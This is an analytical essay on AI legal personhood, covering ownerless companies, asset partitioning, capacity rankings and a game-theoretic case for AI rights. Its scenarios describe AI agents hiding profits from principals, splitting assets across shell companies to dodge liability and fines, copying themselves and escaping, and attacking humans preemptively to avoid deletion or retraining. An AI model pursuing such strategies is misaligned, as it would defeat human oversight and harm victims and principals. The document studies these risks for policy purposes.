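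LoPucki also studied eight jurisdictions outside the United States. All of them required companies to have an owner, but the owner could be another company. Five also required human representatives, and in most of these an AI agent could hire compliant people and replace anyone who disobeyed. Some professional directors have each held more than 4,000 directorships. *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, Häusermann's response to Bayern, draws on Swiss law, which is stricter because it gives human managing directors duties that nobody can take away.

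### What removing the owner would change

Bayern thinks this poses little danger, because software can already do the same things with the help of one willing person. The American Law Institute says his later book, *Autonomous Organizations*, argues that such companies are less frightening than they sound. If Rosa never checks on her LLC, it will behave the same way whether or not she is still a member.

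LoPucki gives three reasons why removing the human matters. Software may do things that even an unscrupulous owner would refuse to do, outsiders cannot threaten it with prison or disgrace, and it is easy to copy. The first reason depends on the software, since Claude refused to invent even a birth date in Andon Labs' December test. The second is stronger. Police who suspect Rosa's company of fraud can question her and threaten to charge her, and she can then stop the software. If the company has no human owner, the police can threaten only its money, and they need a court or a hosting company to stop the software.

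A company with no human owner to take money out could reinvest everything it earned for as long as it lasted. In *Human Indignity*, Yampolskiy (2018) calculates that $1 million would grow to $1.6 trillion in 150 years at the rate of return of the past century, which implies about 10% a year before inflation. With 3% annual inflation, that would be worth about $19 billion in today's money, and taxes and bad investments would reduce it further.

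Rosa would need a reason to give away $100,000 and all the profits it might earn. LoPucki suggests that founders might want to fund terrorism, support a cause after their own deaths, or satisfy their curiosity. They might also program the company to send them its spare cash, which would give them an income without ownership. Or they might want to avoid blame. If Rosa tells the software to maximise profit, gives up control and later learns that it has committed a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that she intended the crime and might have to settle for a lesser charge of recklessness.

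The main benefit to an AI agent of controlling a company is a lawful identity. An agent that has extorted bitcoin could pose as a human, but LoPucki argues that it could never rely on this, because business partners eventually expect to meet the person. A company, however, can send a different employee to every meeting without arousing suspicion.

### How one state's rules reach the others

Bayern needs only one state to accept his reading, because American courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about how its owners and managers run it. This internal-affairs rule spares a company with offices in 30 states, for example, from having to follow conflicting rules for choosing its directors.

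Suppose 49 states required every LLC to have a human member and one did not. Rosa could form her LLC in that state and open an office in Ohio. Ohio could tax the LLC, apply its wage and safety laws, and make it name someone to receive court papers. But Ohio would ordinarily let the state that registered the LLC decide who may control it.

That state would also collect the fees. LoPucki reports that company registrations provided more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. A state that adds restrictions risks losing this income, because founders can register elsewhere without moving their staff or computers. LoPucki concludes that competition for registrations pushes states towards having no meaningful rules. Delaware's draft law for an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC) would add a company form designed for AI to this market.

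Existing companies can also move their registration to another jurisdiction. Six of the eight foreign jurisdictions in LoPucki's study let companies move both in and out, by merging, converting or selling their assets to a new company. Japan and China allowed neither. An AI-run company that expected a hostile law could therefore move its registration before the law took effect.

LoPucki's conclusion that states cannot regulate AI-run companies goes further than the evidence. A state can set conditions for out-of-state companies that want to do business there, as long as it does not interfere with interstate commerce. Ohio could try requiring every company with an office in the state to have a human in charge. States have mostly chosen not to do this. A company might challenge such a law, because Delaware's Supreme Court has held that the Constitution requires the internal-affairs rule, under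 which the state where a company is formed governs how it is run. Congress could avoid the problem by setting a national rule.

Any such rule would be hard to enforce without knowing who controls each company. LoPucki describes an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set up companies, in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. In 2021 Congress passed a law that made many companies report their owners to the federal government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

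### Forming companies repeatedly

An AI-run company can form other companies. Bayern compares legal personhood to fire, because anyone who has it can pass it on. LoPucki found that registering a company could cost as little as $70, so a hundred would cost $7,000. Each new company can make contracts, own property and sue, and creditors of the other companies normally cannot reach its assets. The AI agent could then act through a hundred separate legal entities, but forming them would not give it more money.

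Extra companies in other jurisdictions could still help an AI agent survive a change in the law. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning companies that software controls. An AI agent with a company in one of them would have a 10% chance of keeping it. If it had a company in each and the decisions were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Legislatures often copy one another, so the true figure would be lower.

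Many rules also apply to each company separately. If a hosting business limited each customer to renting 1,000 chips, an AI agent controlling ten companies could rent 10,000. Yampolskiy warns of disposable companies, which would carry out an illegal task for the company that created them and then cease to exist.

People can also form companies in bulk, but they need someone to run each one. LoPucki points out that hiring managers is slow and risky, and that if one person runs all the companies, a court may treat them as a single business. Software can instead copy itself and have each copy run a company. But if the copies pursue the same goal, a court could still treat the companies as a single business.

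### One accident and ten companies

Asset partitioning means dividing property into pools so that creditors of one pool cannot claim the assets in another. Suppose an AI agent controls $1 million, and one of its activities causes $2 million of harm.

| | One company with $1 million | Ten companies with $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Victims recover | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Harm that nobody pays for | $1 million | $1.9 million |
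| AI agent still controls | Nothing | $900,000 |

The AI agent did the same thing in both cases. With *n* companies of equal size, it keeps 1 − 1/*n* of its money after an accident that bankrupts one of them, which is half with two companies and 99% with a hundred.

The split also gives the AI agent less reason to be careful. Suppose the activity has a 10% chance each year of causing the $2 million accident, and a safety system costing $50,000 a year would prevent it. The system is worth buying because it prevents $200,000 of expected harm a year. If all the money is in one company, the agent expects to lose $100,000 a year without the system, so it buys the system. If the money is in ten companies, the agent expects to lose only $10,000 a year, so it takes the risk.

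Business partners can protect themselves against this. A bank that lends to one of the ten companies can ask the other nine to guarantee the loan, but a pedestrian hit by that company's delivery robot has no chance to ask for a guarantee beforehand.

The victims might still reach some of the other $900,000. When people have used a company to commit fraud or injustice, courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay the company's debts. The victims could also sue a sister company that had been careless, for example by supplying faulty software. But LoPucki notes that courts often decide whether to pierce the veil using the law of the state where the company was formed. A victim in Ohio could therefore depend on a rule that another state wrote to attract companies.

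### Many companies on one model

*Personhood for AI Entities*, a November 2026 paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, extends this analysis. Its abstract, posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), treats AI personhood as a grant of asset partitioning and limited liability, the rule that a company's owners do not owe its debts. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can divide their activities among many companies with very little money in each. Minimum-capital rules for individual companies then have little effect. A $100,000 minimum for each company would change nothing in the example above.

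Zucca's other main concern is that many companies may run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of causing $1 million of harm, and they all pay into one insurance fund. If the accidents are independent, there will be about ten a year on average, and $20 million would be enough in more than 99 years out of 100. If all the companies use one model and a single defect would cause every accident, the average harm is still $10 million a year, but it comes as a 1% chance of losing $1 billion at once. In a year when that happened, the $20 million would cover only 2% of the victims' losses.

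Regulators could miss this danger if they checked only whether the fund was likely to stay solvent. Some insurance rules require enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. A defect with a 0.4% chance of causing a disaster each year falls outside that test, so a fund could hold no capital against it and still comply. Zucca points out that such rules give almost no reward for preventing rare failures that many companies share.

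The developer is in the best position to fix a defect in its model, but Zucca argues that under current rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm. He compares the arrangement to securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells them to investors but must keep at least 5% of the risk. If the developer kept 5% of the $1.9 million that the victims of the ten companies could not recover, it would pay $95,000. Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the unpaid loss, and the full harm if nobody can observe how much safety work it does.

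Zucca would also add together the liabilities of companies under common control. The victims of the $2 million accident could then claim the whole $1 million, even if it was split among ten companies. But they would first have to prove that the same AI agent controlled all ten, which could be difficult if the companies had no human owners and hid who ran them.

### Someone to sue

Hoel and Aguirre warn about machine corporations in *The Rights Monster* (November 2026). The usual argument for AI-run companies is that they at least give victims someone to sue. Daniel Gervais and John Nay made this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, a 2023 essay in *Science*, arguing that putting AI agents inside a legal form could reduce bad behaviour by giving legal action a definite target.

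*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows why victims might be unable to identify the AI system that harmed them. It describes a hypothetical household AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the systems involved no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one was responsible.

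One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Its contracts and payments would be legally valid only with the company's secure digital certificate, so anyone it harmed could trace the action to the company and its human owners. The AI agents running it would have a reason to obey the law, because paying damages would use up money and computing power they needed for their own goals. They would also have a reason to give the certificate only to systems that shared those goals.

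An A-corp with no money would be of little use to victims. Chesterman calls it an "empty formality" to make an AI system pay damages if it owns nothing. Asset partitioning also weakens the incentive to avoid lawsuits, because an AI agent that can lose only $100,000 of its $1 million has much less at stake than one that can lose everything. For their proposal to work, Arbel and colleagues therefore need AI agents to have a lot to lose, which means letting them control substantial resources. Arbel and colleagues also expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt, so the survivors would tend to be those best at keeping their assets.

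Unlike Bayern's ownerless LLC, an A-corp must have identifiable human owners, who might have to pay for harm they could reasonably have prevented. If Rosa owned an A-corp, she would therefore have a reason to keep checking what her AI agent was doing.

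## Which capacities add most, alone and together

An AI agent that runs a company may need no rights of its own, while one that has title to computers and nothing else may be unable to buy electricity for them. Comparing the capacities therefore takes more than one measure. Five tests cover the main ways in which a capacity could help an AI agent gather resources:

1. Income: does it let the agent earn more?
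2. Keeping: does it stop the agent's principal from taking what the agent earns?
3. Protection: does it reduce losses to thieves, creditors and governments?
4. Multiplication: does using it produce further legal positions, as when one company forms another?
5. Addition: does it provide anything that a principal or a hired human could not already provide?

### A simple model of growth

Income, keeping and protection fit into a simple model, which is only an illustration and does not come from the literature:

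wealth next year = wealth now × (1 + *kr*)(1 − *h*)

Here *r* is the yearly return, *k* is the share of its gains the AI agent keeps, and *h* is the fraction of its wealth it loses each year to seizures and court judgments. The table shows what an agent starting with $100,000 and a 20% return would have after ten years.

| What happens each year | *k* | *h* | Wealth after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
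| The principal takes every gain | 0 | 0 | $100,000 |
| The principal takes half of every gain | 0.5 | 0 | $259,000 |
| The agent keeps everything and loses nothing | 1 | 0 | $619,000 |
| The agent keeps every gain but loses 10% of its wealth | 1 | 10% | $216,000 |

An agent that securely keeps half of its gains ends up richer than one that keeps them all but loses 10% of its wealth a year, because *h* applies to all of the agent's wealth and *k* only to the year's gain. In the first year, handing over half the gain costs $10,000, whereas losing 10% of the total costs $12,000. An agent that lost a sixth of its wealth every year would not get any richer.

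Contracting mainly raises *r*, because it lets the agent borrow, hire and rent. Owning property raises *k* above zero if the principal cannot cancel the title. The power to sue lowers *h* by deterring theft and raises *r* a little because more customers pay their bills. Immunities against the government also lower *h*. A company can improve *r* and *h*, but its owners decide *k* as long as they can take money out.

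The model starts the agent with $100,000 of its own, though no AI agent legally owns money today. It also assumes the agent makes money, but all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' December test lost money. An agent that lost 20% a year would have about $11,000 left after ten years, and the right to keep its gains would be worth nothing to it. The model also holds the return at 20% as the fortune grows, while real investors tend to run out of good opportunities.

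Losses may also come all at once instead of steadily. If the agent had a 10% chance each year of losing everything, its average result would still be $216,000, but it would have a 35% chance of ending with $619,000 and a 65% chance of ending with nothing. Asset partitioning helps by turning the risk of losing everything into a risk of smaller losses.

### Scoring the capacities

The equation does not include multiplication or addition, so the next table scores each capacity on all five tests. The scores are rough judgements.

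| Capacity | Income | Keeping | Protection | Multiplication | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting | High: credit, staff and long rentals | None | Low: a host that cancels early owes damages | Medium: each contract creates new claims | Low with a willing principal, high without one |
| Owning property | Medium: rent and collateral | High, if the principal cannot cancel the title | Medium: other people have a duty to keep off | Medium: the agent can lease, pledge and sell | High: gains that the principal cannot take |
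| Suing | Medium: more customers pay | Low, unless the agent also has title | High against private people | Low | High if no human would sue, or if the principal is the defendant |
| Forming companies | High: a company can borrow, hire and trade | Depends on the owners | High: splits assets into separate pools | High: each company can form others | Low with an attentive owner, high with none |
| Immunities | Low: lenders prefer secure borrowers | High, if they bind the principal | High against governments | None | Medium: companies already have many, but these do not protect an AI agent from its principal |

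Legal capacities can multiply each other's effects because one legal position can give access to others. Arbel and colleagues count rights as a resource in themselves, since the law reserves many activities for people with permission. For example, some private investments are open only to accredited investors, and a business needs a licence to use someone else's trademark. An AI agent with a bank account and a record of repaying debts might therefore have opportunities that a richer agent with a secret wallet would not.

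### Evidence from human economies

Research on human economies gives some support for ranking secure ownership above contract enforcement. In *Unbundling Institutions*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2005) studied former European colonies and separated two things that economists usually measure together: how well a country protects property from its government and powerful elites, and how easily private citizens can enforce contracts against each other.

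A correlation would not show what causes growth, because rich countries can afford better courts. Acemoglu and Johnson used colonial history to get around this problem. Britain left its colonies simpler court procedures than France did, which still affects how easily people can collect a debt. Europeans tended to leave weaker checks on rulers in places where disease killed many settlers or with a large local population to exploit, and this still affects the risk of expropriation.

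Acemoglu and Johnson found that protection from expropriation had a large effect on income, investment and lending. Once they allowed for it, contract enforcement seemed to have no effect on any of the three, although countries with weak enforcement had less developed stock markets. They think this is because people can work around bad courts. They cite a World Bank estimate that enforcing a simple commercial debt took 495 days in the Dominican Republic and 50 in New Zealand. A Dominican lender could charge more interest or lend only to people she knew. She would have no such remedy against a government that took her savings, because the government also controls the courts.

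An AI agent's principal has similar power over the agent. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) points out that an AI system could try to agree with its owner to split the proceeds of a deal, but the owner would be free to break the promise. A better contract would not solve this problem, so the agent needs legal title that its owner cannot cancel.

The comparison is weaker for contracting. The Dominican lender had a contract she could enforce, even if the court was slow, and a reputation among people who knew her. An AI agent without the power to contract would have no claim to enforce, and a good reputation means less if a system can default and return under a new name. The study is therefore better evidence that secure ownership is valuable than that AI agents could manage without contracts.

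### Capacities in pairs

**Contract without property.** Salib and Goldstein call contract rights "mostly useless" to an AI system that cannot own property, because others could take whatever it earned. In the model, growth depends on *k* times *r*, so raising one has no effect while the other is zero. An agent that starts with $100,000 still has $100,000 after ten years if it earns 20% a year but keeps none of it, or if it can keep everything but earns nothing because nobody can make a binding deal with it. An agent with both capacities has $619,000.

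An AI agent that can make contracts but not own property could still trade its work for server time to keep running. But the right to contract is probably of little use on its own to an agent trying to grow. Salib and Goldstein describe AI systems using small contracts to secure one unit of computing power after another. An agent doing this needs a contract to get each unit and property rights to keep it while acquiring the next. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* also recommends these two rights, but because they would lead to better economic outcomes once AI workers are common.

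**Property without the right to sue.** Suppose theft costs an AI agent 5% of its wealth a year because it cannot sue. After ten years it would have $371,000 instead of $619,000, which is still far more than the $100,000 it would have if its principal took every gain.

Insecure property can also lower the return, because it frightens away business partners. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which used the threat of prosecution to extort money from the wealthiest Jewish merchants. Foreigners could not recover credit they had given a Portuguese merchant once the Inquisition imprisoned him, so they became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant. If similar fears cut the AI agent's return from 20% to 12%, it would have only $186,000 after ten years.

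The agent could limit the damage without going to court. It could insure its computers, ask for payment in advance, or sell its unpaid invoices at a discount to a collection firm, if the law let the firm enforce them. Some rights to sue would be harder to replace than others. Salib and Goldstein think an AI system would need to be able to sue over deliberate harm, because people who were free to destroy it could make offers that were really threats. They are less sure that it would need to sue over carelessness, since very capable systems might be able to avoid most accidents.

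**Company control alone.** An AI agent that controls a company can contract, hold assets and sue in the company's name. Its weakness is *k*. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner who disliked the agent's private aims might take all the money as dividends and close the company. But if the company was doing well, the owner might prefer to let the agent use some of the company's assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary. An owner who withdrew half of each year's gains would leave $259,000 in the company after ten years, though the agent could use that money only while the owner allowed it.

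If courts accepted a company without owners, no one could take its profits as dividends. An AI agent that controlled the company would then have roughly the same benefits as if it could own property, make contracts and sue in its own name.

### A ranking

Controlling a company would add the most to an AI agent's power if no human could take that control back, because it would bring most of the other capacities with it. Among the capacities an agent might hold in its own name, the most valuable is ownership that its principal cannot cancel. Principals already sign contracts and file lawsuits that benefit their agents, but today they can break a promise to leave an agent's earnings alone.

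Contracting comes next. An agent with no access to contracts would earn almost nothing, but a principal or a hired human can often sign for it. The power to sue and immunities against the government come last, and their order depends on how much the agent owns. An agent with 1,000 customers who each owe it $300 would benefit more from being able to sue, while one with $50 billion would benefit more from immunities, because a government would be a greater threat to its fortune than any thief.

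Immunities against the government may add less than Acemoglu and Johnson's results might suggest, because a government may leave an AI agent's wealth alone even if no constitution requires it to. Salib and Goldstein point out that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who cannot vote. Few governments tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because doing so would destroy the benefits of trading with them. But AI agents might have less of this protection. Immigrants can leave or ask their home countries for help, whereas an AI agent has no home country and would find it hard to move a data centre.

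Very strong immunities can also reduce income. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems own their weights and the computing resources they need to exist, and that this ownership be as inalienable as a human's right to bodily integrity. If that meant an agent could not give up its computers even voluntarily, the agent would be safer but would grow more slowly, because it could not offer them as collateral.

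### Loyal, deceived and absent principals

Which capacities add most depends on the principal. A loyal principal wants its AI agent to succeed and lets it use the proceeds. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which a man called Brad asks Amer, an AI system, to manage his intellectual property or run a nonprofit he founded, using its own economic judgement rather than following fixed instructions. While Brad is alive, solvent and happy with the arrangement, he can sign contracts, own property and sue on Amer's behalf, so giving Amer legal capacities of its own would add almost nothing. The capacity to own property would become valuable if Brad died, went bankrupt or changed his mind.

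*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* warns that the line between managing someone else's property and holding one's own "can dissolve quickly in practice". It suggests that letting an AI system spend within fixed limits may be as far as current law can reasonably go. The warning is fair as long as nobody challenges the arrangement. But if Brad's creditors go to court, the judge will treat the property as Brad's, and Amer will have no say.

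An AI agent might also deceive the company it acts for by hiding some of the profits and using them for purposes the company would reject. Such an agent already keeps some of its gains, but only until the company finds out. If the company has a 20% chance of discovering the scheme each year, the agent has about an 11% chance of hiding it for ten years.

Contracting and forming companies may matter more than a right to own property to an agent that deceives its principal. If the agent hid money from the company it works for, a right to own property would not make the money lawfully its own, because that company could sue to get it back. Forming companies would help more, since the agent could hide the money under other names. Contracting in its own name would also help, because the bills would no longer go to the company it works for. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems comprehensive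 privacy rights partly because a system could use them as cover while it developed powerful new abilities.

An AI agent with no principal has the most to gain from legal capacities. Every capacity in the table would give it something new, because it has nobody to sign, own or sue for it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that even shell companies and trusts depend on human directors or beneficiaries, although a company without members would be an exception if courts accepted one. Contracting and owning would still add little separately but a great deal together. Suing would move up the ranking, because nobody else would pursue a thief on the agent's behalf.

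### One system or many copies

Splitting money among copies does not make it grow faster. If an AI agent divides $100,000 equally among 100 copies, each gets $1,000. If each copy earns 20% a year, together they will have $619,000 after ten years, the same amount a single system would have at that rate.

Copying helps when the copies can do more paid work. Suppose a copy costs $2,000 a month to run and customers pay $2,200 for its work. If the agent spends all its income on more copies and can find enough customers and chips, its money will slightly more than triple in a year. A human consultant cannot expand like this, because she has to recruit and train other people. The agent would need contracts with its customers and hosts, and title to the surplus. Without title, its owner would decide how many copies to run.

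Arbel and colleagues expect that AI agents running companies would have less reason to copy themselves, because each new copy would have to share the company's existing money. A copy that escaped to outside computers would be "unbanked", and sellers of computing power would prefer to deal with a company they could sue. They also think the cost of registering and funding companies would discourage an agent from forming one for every copy. Having to share money does limit copies that earn less than they cost. Registration is a weaker barrier because it is cheap. An escaped copy could still pay for servers in advance with cryptocurrency.

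Copies of an AI system may treat their wealth as a single fortune or compete for it, depending on their goals. Arbel and colleagues describe a system whose goal is for users to get help, no matter which copy provides it. Its copies could safely share a bank account. If each copy's goal were to provide the help itself, they would compete for the money. Copies with different instructions might also compete, such as one told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book a flight to Copenhagen.

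Copies of an AI agent with a common goal could divide a fortune among themselves. If a law limited every AI agent to $1 million, 1,000 copies with $619,000 each would all comply, but together they would control $619 million. Agents with different goals might also act alike if they ran on the same model. Kolt expects a handful of models to underlie many of the AI agents that work on legal texts, so seemingly different agents could act in highly correlated ways. In markets, many agents might likewise buy the same chips at once without coordinating.

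Copying would be far more profitable if the law gave something to every copy. *Against Coercion* leaves open how to count AI systems that can be copied. Suppose each copy counted separately and owned the $30,000 worth of computers it needed. An agent that started 1,000 copies on a company's hardware could claim $30 million worth of machines without earning anything. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to reproduce, partly because copies made without oversight could quickly outnumber humans by orders of magnitude.

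## Whether these capacities would prevent conflict or feed it

An AI agent that could own property, make contracts and sue would find it much easier to grow rich. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) nevertheless argues that advanced AI systems should have these three capacities, because a system that could get what it wanted by trading would have less reason to attack humans. Opponents of AI rights fear that such a system could take control without attacking anyone.

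The proposal concerns future AI systems whose goals partly conflict with human goals and which plan around what humans are likely to do. They might win a conflict with humanity but could not count on it. They need not be conscious or hate anyone.

### Why both sides would attack

Suppose a company finds that its AI system's goals overlap with its own by only 40%. A replacement with an 80% overlap would be worth much more, so the company wants to delete or retrain the system. The law allows this because the system is the company's property, and the police would probably help if the system resisted. Deletion would keep the system from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to strike first, and humans who foresee this have a reason to act even sooner.

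Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI systems as players in a game where each side chooses once whether to attack or ignore the other. Humans could attack by deleting AI systems, retraining them or taking total control of them. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AI systems 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
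| Humans ignore AI systems | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI systems 3,000 |

If AI systems attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If AI systems hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, so it is their dominant strategy. The same is true for AI systems. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back.

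Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order depends on the assumptions that a winner gains what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys resources, and that attacking is easier than defending. If defence were easier, each side might prefer not to attack when the other is peaceful. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

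Threatening AI systems with punishment would not change the result. A system that already expects deletion has little to fear from a fine.

### Why protection from harm would not be enough

A legislature could instead forbid humans from deleting AI systems or changing their goals. In Hohfeld's terms, this would give each system a claim against harm but no legal powers, so its owner could still direct all its work.

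In Salib and Goldstein's model of this law, humans can exploit AI systems or ignore them, and AI systems can attack or obey. The law moves 1,500 from humans to AI systems when humans exploit and AI systems obey. Obeying now gives AI systems 1,500, compared with 1,000 for attacking, and humans still get more from exploiting (3,500) than from ignoring (3,000), so the result is peace.

But this peace depends heavily on the numbers. If the law moves an amount *x*, AI systems obey only if *x* is more than 1,000. Humans keep exploiting only if 5,000 − *x* is more than 3,000, so *x* must be less than 2,000. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, *x* would have to be more than 1,000 and less than 999, which is impossible. The peace also depends on humans continuing to exploit AI systems. If humans became more generous and left the systems alone, the systems would gain most by attacking.

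AI systems would also have reason to doubt that the protection would last, because everything they gain from it comes at human expense. If AI systems were growing stronger, humans would be tempted to withdraw the protection and attack while they could still win. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Peloponnesian War, which Thucydides blamed on Spartan alarm at the growth of Athens.

### How small trades change the payoffs

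The two sides could make ordinary contracts, such as trading server time for a vaccine, but they could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from a completed trade. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and the seller gets nothing, so neither side risks trading. If courts enforce the contract, that buyer ends up with only 2 after paying damages and legal costs, so both sides keep their promises.

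A gain of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack happens once, and trade can continue. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, and the game looks like this:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems trade |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AI systems 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| Humans trade | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

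Attack is no longer the dominant strategy, because a side that expects the other to trade does better by trading too. Humans also benefit from keeping the arrangement, because trade creates wealth, whereas protection from harm only divides what already exists.

Contracts depend on the other two capacities, because an AI system must be able to keep what it earns and to refuse offers that are really threats. Tort rights also provide much of the protection from harm, though that protection would be inadequate on its own.

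Mutual attack remains possible even with trade, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Let *V* be the value of continued trade to each side. With the payoffs above, a side does better by trading only if the chance that the other side will also trade is above 1,000/(*V* − 4,000). That threshold is 91% if *V* is 5,100, 50% if it is 6,000 and 17% if it is 10,000. Trade that is worth only slightly more than conquest therefore requires much trust. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights would help create this trust by showing AI systems that humans intend to cooperate.

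The model also leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally mean only that more trades are needed before peace becomes the better choice. But if each trade had a 0.1% chance of being the last, even a series with no fixed end would be worth only 3,000 on average (3/0.001). For trade to be worth more than 5,000, that chance must be below 0.06%. If the parties trade daily, that limit allows about a 20% chance each year that trade will end, but if they trade once a year, it allows only 0.06%. Larger gains from each trade would raise the limit.

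Salib and Goldstein also count 5,000 as an attacker's total payoff whenever it attacks, as if it would lose everything it had earned by trading. An attacker that kept those earnings would base its decision only on whether another 1,667 trades were likely to follow. Peace would therefore still depend on the prospect of many more trades, however long it had already lasted.

In *44*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Salib readily accepted that the model is too simple (Filan, 2025). It unrealistically has only two players and no discounting, and Salib said its purpose was to guide intuition.

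Some research on human conflict supports the idea that trade reduces it. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914, and Salib and Goldstein list the First World War among the wars that fear of a rising rival may have caused. These cases also involve only humans, who, unlike AI agents, cannot copy themselves or live without food.

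### If human work loses its value

Trade can keep the peace only while humans have something to sell. AI systems might buy land or machines from them, but only until humans had sold all that the systems wanted. In the long run, the argument that trade prevents conflict therefore depends on AI systems wanting to buy human labour.

Salib and Goldstein reply that people can profit from trading with someone who is better than they are at everything. They imagine Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Economists say that Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns.

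An AI system might hire humans for the same reason. Suppose its main goal is to find prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many, and it is short of computer chips. Any chip it uses to control a maintenance robot can't be used to find primes. It could pay humans to look after its servers instead, even if robots would do the work better. As the system got better at finding primes, each chip would become more valuable to it, so hiring humans could become more worthwhile.

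The outcome would be very different if the system were short of energy, because humans need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein admit that such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They suggest that AI systems might invent better ways to generate energy and end the shortage, but nothing guarantees this.

Filan also said that human wages might be too low to live on, even though comparative advantage ensures that some trade could benefit both sides. Filan added that a very advanced system might use more resources explaining a job to a human than doing it. Salib agreed that both could happen.

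Conflict could start long before human labour became worthless. If humans and AIs both knew that trade would end in 2050, each would expect an attack then and have a reason to attack first. The other side could foresee this too, so the expected fight would move earlier and earlier. Salib told Filan that people should be "medium worried" about this reasoning. Salib argues that trade can still keep the peace if neither side can predict when it will end. This implies that research into the future value of human labour could make conflict more likely.

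Guive Assadi offers a reply that does not depend on human labour. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. Talking to Filan (2026) in *48*, a later episode of the same podcast, he imagined humans living on income from land and shares while AI systems did all the work. He argued that AI systems would leave this property alone because taking it would make their own property less secure.

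Assadi compared this to Alaska, whose property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and divide that property among themselves, but each would then worry about being next. Filan objected that AI systems could safely exclude humans if humans produced nothing. Assadi answered that every AI system may one day be obsolete too, so a system with savings would not want a rule that lets others take the property of anyone who is no longer useful.

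This is plausible if AI systems expect newer ones to replace them, as newer models replaced Anthropic's office shopkeeper. But property systems have often excluded groups without collapsing. Roman masters held property securely for centuries while the law barred their slaves from owning any. AI systems could likewise protect one another's savings and exclude humans, unless they feared that they would later be excluded too.

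### If wealth makes attack pay

An AI system could use its earnings to buy weapons, political influence or computing power for research that made it more capable. Salib and Goldstein reply that being able to win a war does not make it worthwhile. Salib gave Filan the example of the United States, which could seize Guatemala's resources by force but generally prefers to buy them.

To illustrate the cost of fighting, they imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. If each side has an even chance of taking the remaining 80%, each would get 40% on average. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40%. The last two rows below extend their example to stronger AI systems.

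| AI systems' chance of winning | AI systems' average share from war | Humans' average share from war | Human shares that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | Between 40% and 60% |
| 90% | 72% | 8% | Between 8% and 28% |
| 100% | 80% | 0% | Between 0% and 20% |

Even AI systems that were certain to win a war could prefer a settlement, but humans would have to accept much less. If the war would destroy only 1% of resources, AI systems sure of winning would leave humans no more than 1% in a settlement. AI systems' accumulated wealth could therefore lead humans to lose most of what they have, even without a war.

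Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make an eventual war worse. An AI system that might lose a war today could use its wealth to reach a point where it could win one easily and no longer needed to trade with humans. To prevent this, they propose attaching duties to the rights. AI systems would need human oversight to improve their own abilities, and they could not invest in weapons or political influence. They might also have to record how they used their computing power and give regulators copies of their weights.

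These duties would be easier to enforce against a system with wealth to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2024) argue in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* that wealth makes fines a deterrent. The fines would have to be severe, because a secret research programme might harm nobody until it was too late. Regulators would need to base the fine on how much the breach could have helped the system escape control.

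The weak point is detection, because a system that plans around human behaviour would try to hide its breaches. If it had also divided its money equally among a hundred companies, a fine on one would take at most 1% of it. Salib and Goldstein also want humans to become stronger. For example, humans could prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI systems attacked, which would probably hurt the attackers more than people. But triggering it by mistake would be dangerous.

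### If humans can take the rights back

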